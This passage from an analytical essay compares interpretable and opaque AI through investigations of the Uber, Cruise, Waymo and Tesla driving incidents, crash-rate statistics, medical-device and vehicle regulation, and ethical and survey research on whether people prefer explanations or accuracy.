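| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal, so the software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from the one position that remained, so it usually treated the newly labelled object as stationary. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's way. As a result, the software predicted that the woman would stand still or move along the next lane, although her successive positions formed a line across the road.

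It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, longer than the time left before impact.

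The software did not brake at this point. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the software would only sound a warning and begin to slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

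By a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, and it was still that far away 2.2 seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds, the software expected the "bicycle" to stay in the next lane. A correct prediction then would have left just enough time to stop.

### Readable rules that nobody corrected

Investigators could explain most of this without looking inside a neural network, because the labels, the predicted paths and the one-second wait all had names. Uber could also change the rules directly. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, dropped the one-second wait and could increase the braking four times as fast. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a new version, the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away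 and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself. It had also made other changes to the software, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

Developers could run the same test on an opaque network, since they do not need to understand the model to replay a recording. The readable records were useful for deciding what to change.

But Uber's engineers could have read the same rules before the crash. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and someone could have asked what happened to an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The NTSB's findings are largely about Uber as an organisation, which had an inadequate safety culture, rarely checked on its operators and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

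Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they may be too favourable, but a simple second system would probably have helped.

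The investigation did not explain why the software labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle. The records show each label but not the reason for it. Investigators also depended on Uber for the labels, because Volvo's recorders let them check the car's speed and movements but not what Uber's software had detected.

### The wrong kind of impact in San Francisco

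On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports.

The woman had crossed the Cruise car's lane against a signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at 35 km/h, which threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise software was tracking the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before they collided, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not check for collisions between other road users.

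After the Nissan hit her, the software could track her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking immediately would have avoided contact, but the software took another half-second to command the brakes, and the car hit her at 30 km/h.

The car stopped less than two seconds later and moved off again after about a twentieth of a second. According to Exponent, quoted in The Autopian, the lidar sensors that supplied the collision software could detect only the woman's raised leg just before the impact, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. In the recall text published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise says the car's response to a collision depended on details such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case the software made the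 car pull over instead of staying put. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The car dragged the woman about six metres, until the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

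The entry "side impact" links the sensor data to the car's decision to pull over, much as the labels link data to decisions in the Tempe crash. It showed Cruise a specific fault to fix, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise says the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

The records don't settle what counts as a fault. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Cruise blamed the first collision for throwing the woman into the car's path. Before that collision, the car had accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in its lane, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman also objects to this, arguing that accelerating towards a pedestrian leaves less time to react to a surprise and that California's road rules require drivers to slow down.

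Secrecy accounts for much of what outsiders could not learn about this crash. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. By the time Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, yet the company's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

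NHTSA had begun investigating Cruise over concerns that its cars were not careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which involved injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. The agency closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating. The recall had changed only how the cars behaved after a collision, so the investigation ended without a finding on whether they were careful enough beforehand.

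### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past while children could still be crossing. Waymo gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves.

Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars clear of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way. The keep-clear feature had not caused this problem with the previous prediction method.

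Engineers could trace the behaviour to a conflict between two goals that people can understand. Each goal was reasonable, and the fault appeared only after another part of the system changed. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. It is unclear from the report whether Waymo did this by changing a written rule or retraining a network. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

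The incidents continued after the update. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

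At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026. Its software then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

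In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate whether incidents became rarer.

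The query is still open, and it may not show that the fix failed. Waymo may have removed the original fault completely, while remote workers and other parts of the software caused the later incidents. Its explanation could then be correct but cover only some of the incidents. A readable cause helps engineers choose a repair, but they still have to monitor the cars afterwards to find out whether the repair was enough.

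### Fixes that do not need a cause

Waymo first responded to two other problems by restricting where its cars drove. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that slowed down for a flooded lane but did not always stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In another recall described by NHTSA, cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software. Such restrictions work even if nobody knows why the software fails, but only if the company can recognise the dangerous situations in advance.

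Two investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that requires an attentive human driver, involve far more cars. In October 2025 NHTSA opened one into 2.88 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua report, puts the number of reports at 58, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The other investigation concerns poor visibility. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reports that NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, usually the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation covers 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. Coverage from September 2026 mentions no technical cause for either investigation.

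Tesla's end-to-end design may make such a cause harder to identify, because a recording may not show whether the network missed a red light or detected it and followed the car ahead anyway. Engineers might fix the behaviour by training the network on more red lights and checking that it stops at them, but without knowing the cause, they would have to guess which other situations to test.

An inattentive driver complicates these cases further, as in Tempe. When the software makes a mistake, the driver is supposed to catch it, so investigators have to explain both failures.

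### Crashes per million miles

Investigations select the cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show whether a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers overall. That requires a comparison of rates:

reduction = 1 − (fleet crashes / fleet miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

Waymo has by far the most data for such a comparison. Its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and 200 million by the summer of 2026, according to Axios. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, when announcing the school bus recall, said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* repeats a newer company figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but gives no method or margin of error.

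In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a more detailed comparison, based on 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Which human drivers Waymo is compared with matters more. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate raises the human crash rate and makes Waymo look better. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a self-driving fleet could beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

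A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo avoids some of these problems by counting liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over that distance. The reduction is 92%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 99%, by a rough calculation that considers only chance in the two claims. When the comparison included only drivers of newer cars, the reduction was 90%. But Waymo employees helped write the study, and a liability claim depends on who was to blame as well as on whether anyone was hurt.

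The newsletter Understanding AI has also examined reports of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that very few were the Waymo car's fault. That makes it less likely that the low rates result only from the comparison method, but the newsletter relied largely on crash descriptions that Waymo had written.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the evidence about them is weaker. If a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, the probability that it has no deaths is

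P = exp(−human deaths per mile × fleet miles)

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was less deadly than human drivers. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 9% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. City streets, where robotaxis mostly drive, have fewer deaths per mile than the national average, so the required distance is longer there.

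### What an average leaves out

Based on Waymo's record, its cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Like MASAI's results for screening, this record supports using a largely opaque system without explaining its decisions. But a low injury rate can have many causes, including good detection, cautious speeds and easy routes, so it does little to help engineers decide what to repair.

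A crash rate can also miss dangerous behavior. The school bus fault caused no collisions, so it added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, or some 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty version in September 2025 and the completion of the update in November. Injury statistics could have looked excellent throughout that time. School districts and bus cameras helped reveal the fault.

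Most of Waymo's 200 million miles were driven with software versions that its cars no longer use, so updates limit what these totals show, much as they limit medical trials. A company that has made many safe updates will probably make more, so the record is still useful, but it is evidence about the company's testing as much as about the current software.

Statistics may not satisfy the public either. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 post about its system's design as a new attempt to build trust after its cars had killed several pets, though it reports that Waymo denied responding to bad press.

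A month later, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2026). HeadTopics reports that the car was going about 27 km/h in a 40 km/h zone and that NHTSA wants to know whether it was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Even if Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, they may still pass schools too fast, so investigators have to examine what this car detected and when it began to brake.

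## Rules and surveys: what is asked for in place of an explanation

Regulators have to decide what a company must show before doctors or passengers rely on an opaque model. The company can supply test results, records and monitoring data without understanding how its network calculates an answer. It can't reliably supply a reason for a single output, and the main rules in medicine and driving mostly don't require one:

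| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Reason for one output | Test results | Records | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance of imaging software | in force | no | yes | reports of harm | limited |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | applies from August 2028 | only help with interpreting outputs | yes | automatic logs | yes |
| UN regulation on automated driving | not yet in force | no, but perhaps causes of test crashes | yes | data recorder in the car | yes |
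| US crash reporting | renewal requested in 2026 | no | no | crash reports | crashes only |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | passed in 2024, main scheme to follow | no | yes | yes | yes |

### Clearing a scan reader in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that reads scans as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA compares the two devices' purpose, technology and test performance. The maker of a program that flags collapsed lungs therefore needs good results on X-rays, but doesn't have to explain why the program flagged a particular X-ray. The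 maker doesn't normally need a trial like MASAI either.

US law does reward readable reasoning in one place. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if health professionals can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, signals or patterns. The FDA relaxed parts of its policy in January 2026 but kept this limit, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that estimates stroke risk from age and blood pressure might therefore avoid FDA review by showing its formula, but a program that analyses brain scans can't, even if it is interpretable by design.

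The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have also published voluntary principles. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and recommends giving users this information "when available". The maker of an opaque network can therefore follow the principles without providing any. The maker should still describe the training data, known biases and the kinds of patients missing from the data. Such facts can be more useful than a heatmap. For example, the pneumonia label was much more common at one training hospital than at the other, and a buyer who knew this would have had good reason to distrust the pneumonia model's test score.

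The FDA issued more detailed draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the draft's main expectations, including tests on representative groups of patients and monitoring for drift, a loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* includes the final version in its second list, which covers documents the agency plans to publish only "as resources permit". Even the final version would be a nonbinding recommendation.

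A maker can submit a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. The plan might cover retraining the network for new scanners, which the Moorfields retinal system needed. This gets repairs to hospitals faster, but the maker chooses the tests before anyone has seen what the new version gets wrong.

Monitoring is the weakest part of the American system. Makers must report when their software contributes to a patient being harmed, but someone has to notice the connection first. Congress has told the FDA to determine whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had been considering whether to exempt several types of AI radiology software from premarket notification. An exemption would remove the check on test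 results before sale, while there is still no good system for catching failures afterwards.

### What Europe means by interpreting an output

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further, at least on paper. It classes most AI for medical imaging as high-risk. Under Article 13, developers must design such systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, describe features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits, know they may rely on it too much, and can override it.

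How strict this requirement is depends on what it means to interpret an output. A radiologist in MASAI could know how often a risk score of 10 meant cancer, but not why the network gave that score to a particular woman. A well-tested opaque network can comply if knowing how often a score means cancer is enough. If users must also know the reason for each score, suppliers will be tempted to add heatmaps, which gave clinicians little protection against biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

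Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it doesn't cover most scans. It applies only to a list of uses, such as hiring, credit and the triage of emergency patients, and only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Imaging software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. Where the right applies, the organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it may not have to trace the network's calculation.

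None of the high-risk duties apply to hospitals' imaging software yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. Meanwhile, European medical-device law still requires evidence of safety and performance.

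### The United Nations' safety case

In June 2026, governments approved two parallel UN texts on automated driving, described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as Japan and EU members, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to write into their own law.

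The binding text, Regulation No. 185, is not in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They also combine tests with safety documentation from the manufacturer.

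Both UN texts centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. A company might claim that its car can cope with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The evidence could be simulations, track tests with dummies and recordings from real streets, and the company would have to argue why these cover the situations the car will meet. The company must also state where and in what weather the car can drive, have its safety management audited and install a recorder for safety-relevant data. Authorities can ask for more tests.

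The draft says the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits and prescribes no technology, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and no single approach would count as better, so two companies could pass using different measures of safety. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative acknowledged that the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the company's management and monitoring.

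A safety case has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, because manufacturers can tune a car to pass those tests. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, warns of this in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) and recommends randomised scenarios. But a safety case protects the public only if the assessor can find the gaps in it, and the Forum notes that most of the necessary skills are in private companies.

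An end-to-end driving model can pass such an assessment even if nobody can interpret it, but this becomes a problem when it crashes. In May 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed that a company whose car is involved in a collision during approval testing should have to find and explain the root cause. If the system contributed, the company would also have to show how it had dealt with the causes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Engineers could follow the changing labels in a system like Uber's, but with a single network they might only be able to show that, after retraining, it no longer crashes when they replay the scene.

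Japan raised this problem in October 2026. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that people can't see how end-to-end systems reach decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the UN group to identify the issues, discuss requirements for such systems and then amend the rules. The group is due to start its second phase on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver drafts. Its mandate requires rules to be technology-neutral, so a special requirement for end-to-end models would be awkward. A duty to find the cause of every crash would be neutral in wording, but some companies would find it much harder to fulfil than others.

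The Netherlands proposes to supervise how companies manage their data, testing and changes to AI models, partly so that authorities don't have to reapprove a model after every update. The International Transport Forum instead recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, and argues that this keeps known risks from returning. Waymo's school bus incidents are a reason to doubt this argument, because they continued after the company had identified a cause and updated its cars.

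Monitoring can also cover warning signs that appear before a crash. The European Commission tested such signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes of ordinary cars. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Measuring this distance requires no access to the model. But this check would miss a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus while keeping its distance from everything around it.

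### Reports in America, inspectors in Britain

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries are expected to start incorporating a UN template or explain why they have not. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases, but it is taking comments until July 2027.

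NHTSA does require crash reports. In 2026 it asked to renew this requirement for three years, with fewer details to report. A report describes what happened but doesn't have to explain the model's output. The rule covers only crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report a serious fault, such as its cars driving past school buses, if no crash results.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. Cruise's early reports to regulators left out that its car had dragged a woman, which shows why such a rule might matter more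 than access to the neural network.

The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. They can demand records and information, but they can't obtain an explanation that the company doesn't have. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Aspirin and the case for testing over explaining

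The best-known defence of this approach is *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London. He argues that doctors have long relied on treatments they knew worked without knowing why. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and still aren't sure why it helps. Plausible theories have also led them to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful.

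London concludes that doctors should not prefer a readable model to a more accurate opaque one, because patients' health would suffer. In mammography, using AsymMirai instead of Mirai would reduce accuracy. He adds that people may mistake the correlations in readable models for causes. His conclusion applies only if researchers have tested the opaque model for the specific task and doctors use it only for that task.

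Most AI devices on the American market don't clearly meet a standard as strict as the one for drugs. A new drug normally has to succeed in controlled trials with patients, while an imaging program can be cleared if it is shown to be equivalent to an older product and tested on stored scans. The pneumonia model that identified the hospital did very well on such a test. London's argument therefore supports the network in MASAI much more strongly than it supports an average cleared device.

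Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods can't provide reasons for individual patients, not that reasons are unimportant. Like Rudin, they object that a heatmap leaves doctors to guess what the model detected. They prefer thorough validation to a legal requirement for explanations, and would keep explanation methods for developers looking for faults.

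Later experiments with heatmaps mostly support them. But their criticism is of explanations added to finished models, and Rudin draws the opposite conclusion from much the same weakness, namely that hospitals should use models that are interpretable by design. The disagreement matters most when the interpretable model is less accurate, because London has no objection to one that is equally accurate.

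### What a trial does not give

One reply to London is that networks are less stable than drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a network's input changes with the scanner, its settings and the patients, and the network itself changes with updates. Knowing a mechanism also helps doctors anticipate problems. Aspirin blocks an enzyme that helps blood to clot, so doctors know to watch for bleeding with it and with similar drugs. Nobody can work out from a network's parameters which new scanner will cause it to make errors. London can answer that hospitals should test the model again whenever conditions change. This works for a new scanner, but not for changes that nobody notices or for unfamiliar situations on the road, which turn up without warning.

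Another reply is that people are owed reasons even if the model is accurate. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that patients can't weigh a recommendation against their own values if the doctor doesn't know what it is based on. A woman with a high mammogram score is in this position. Further tests will often help, since a biopsy shows whether there are cancer cells. A five-year risk score is harder to defend, because no test can confirm it when she has to decide.

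Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on people's interest in being able to plan and to contest mistakes. A rejected borrower who knows the reason can correct a false entry or pay off a debt. The argument is strong for loans and jobs but weaker for scans, because a patient can do little with the knowledge that her lung's texture raised her score. The EU's right to an explanation makes roughly the same distinction.

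People hit by a driverless car have a different claim to an explanation, because they never agreed to rely on the model. Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer pays the victim if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim can be compensated without proving what went wrong inside the software. Victims and their families may still want to know why the accident happened and whether it could happen again. Running a corrected version of the software on a replay of the scene can help answer the second question even if nobody can answer the first.

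### Accuracy or explanation: what people choose

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants generally liked interpretable AI, and considered interpretability more important when a decision had high stakes or distributed something scarce. But when more interpretability meant less accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same cases.

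Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) gave people more time to think by holding two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members. The jurors voted on hypothetical AI systems that were either more accurate or easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but considered explanations at least as important in the other two, hiring and criminal justice. Their reasons included that explanations help people improve their prospects and discover bias, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument.

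In both studies the researchers told people how accurate each system was. A real hospital has to find that out for itself, and a readable model can make it easier to discover that a test score is inflated. Someone who chooses accuracy in a survey therefore doesn't necessarily trust a supplier's accuracy figure.

*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023), a newer survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain, seems to contradict these results. Only 10% thought that the most accurate decision mattered more than an explanation. Another 31% wanted explanations in some situations even at the expense of accuracy, 26% wanted them always, and 26% wanted humans to make all the decisions and be able to explain them. But respondents were asked about AI decisions in general and weren't told how much accuracy they would lose by getting an explanation. Those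 who were thinking of a job application may well answer differently if asked about a stroke.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes to choose between descriptions of hospital AI that differed in several features, and calculated how much each feature influenced the choices. A doctor's final responsibility for the treatment had a weight of 46.8%, an explanation of the decision 27.3%, and tests for discrimination 14.8%. The system's accuracy had less weight than any of these. These weights depend on the options offered. Accuracy would probably have mattered far more if the descriptions had included a system that missed half of all cancers.

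In experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people believed they understood a doctor's medical decisions better than an algorithm's, but that much of their understanding of the doctor's decisions was an illusion. This belief made them less willing to use the algorithm, and a short description of how the algorithm works made them more willing. This is a reason to be cautious about basing rules on surveys, because a description can make people more willing to use a model without helping them judge whether it is right about their own scan.
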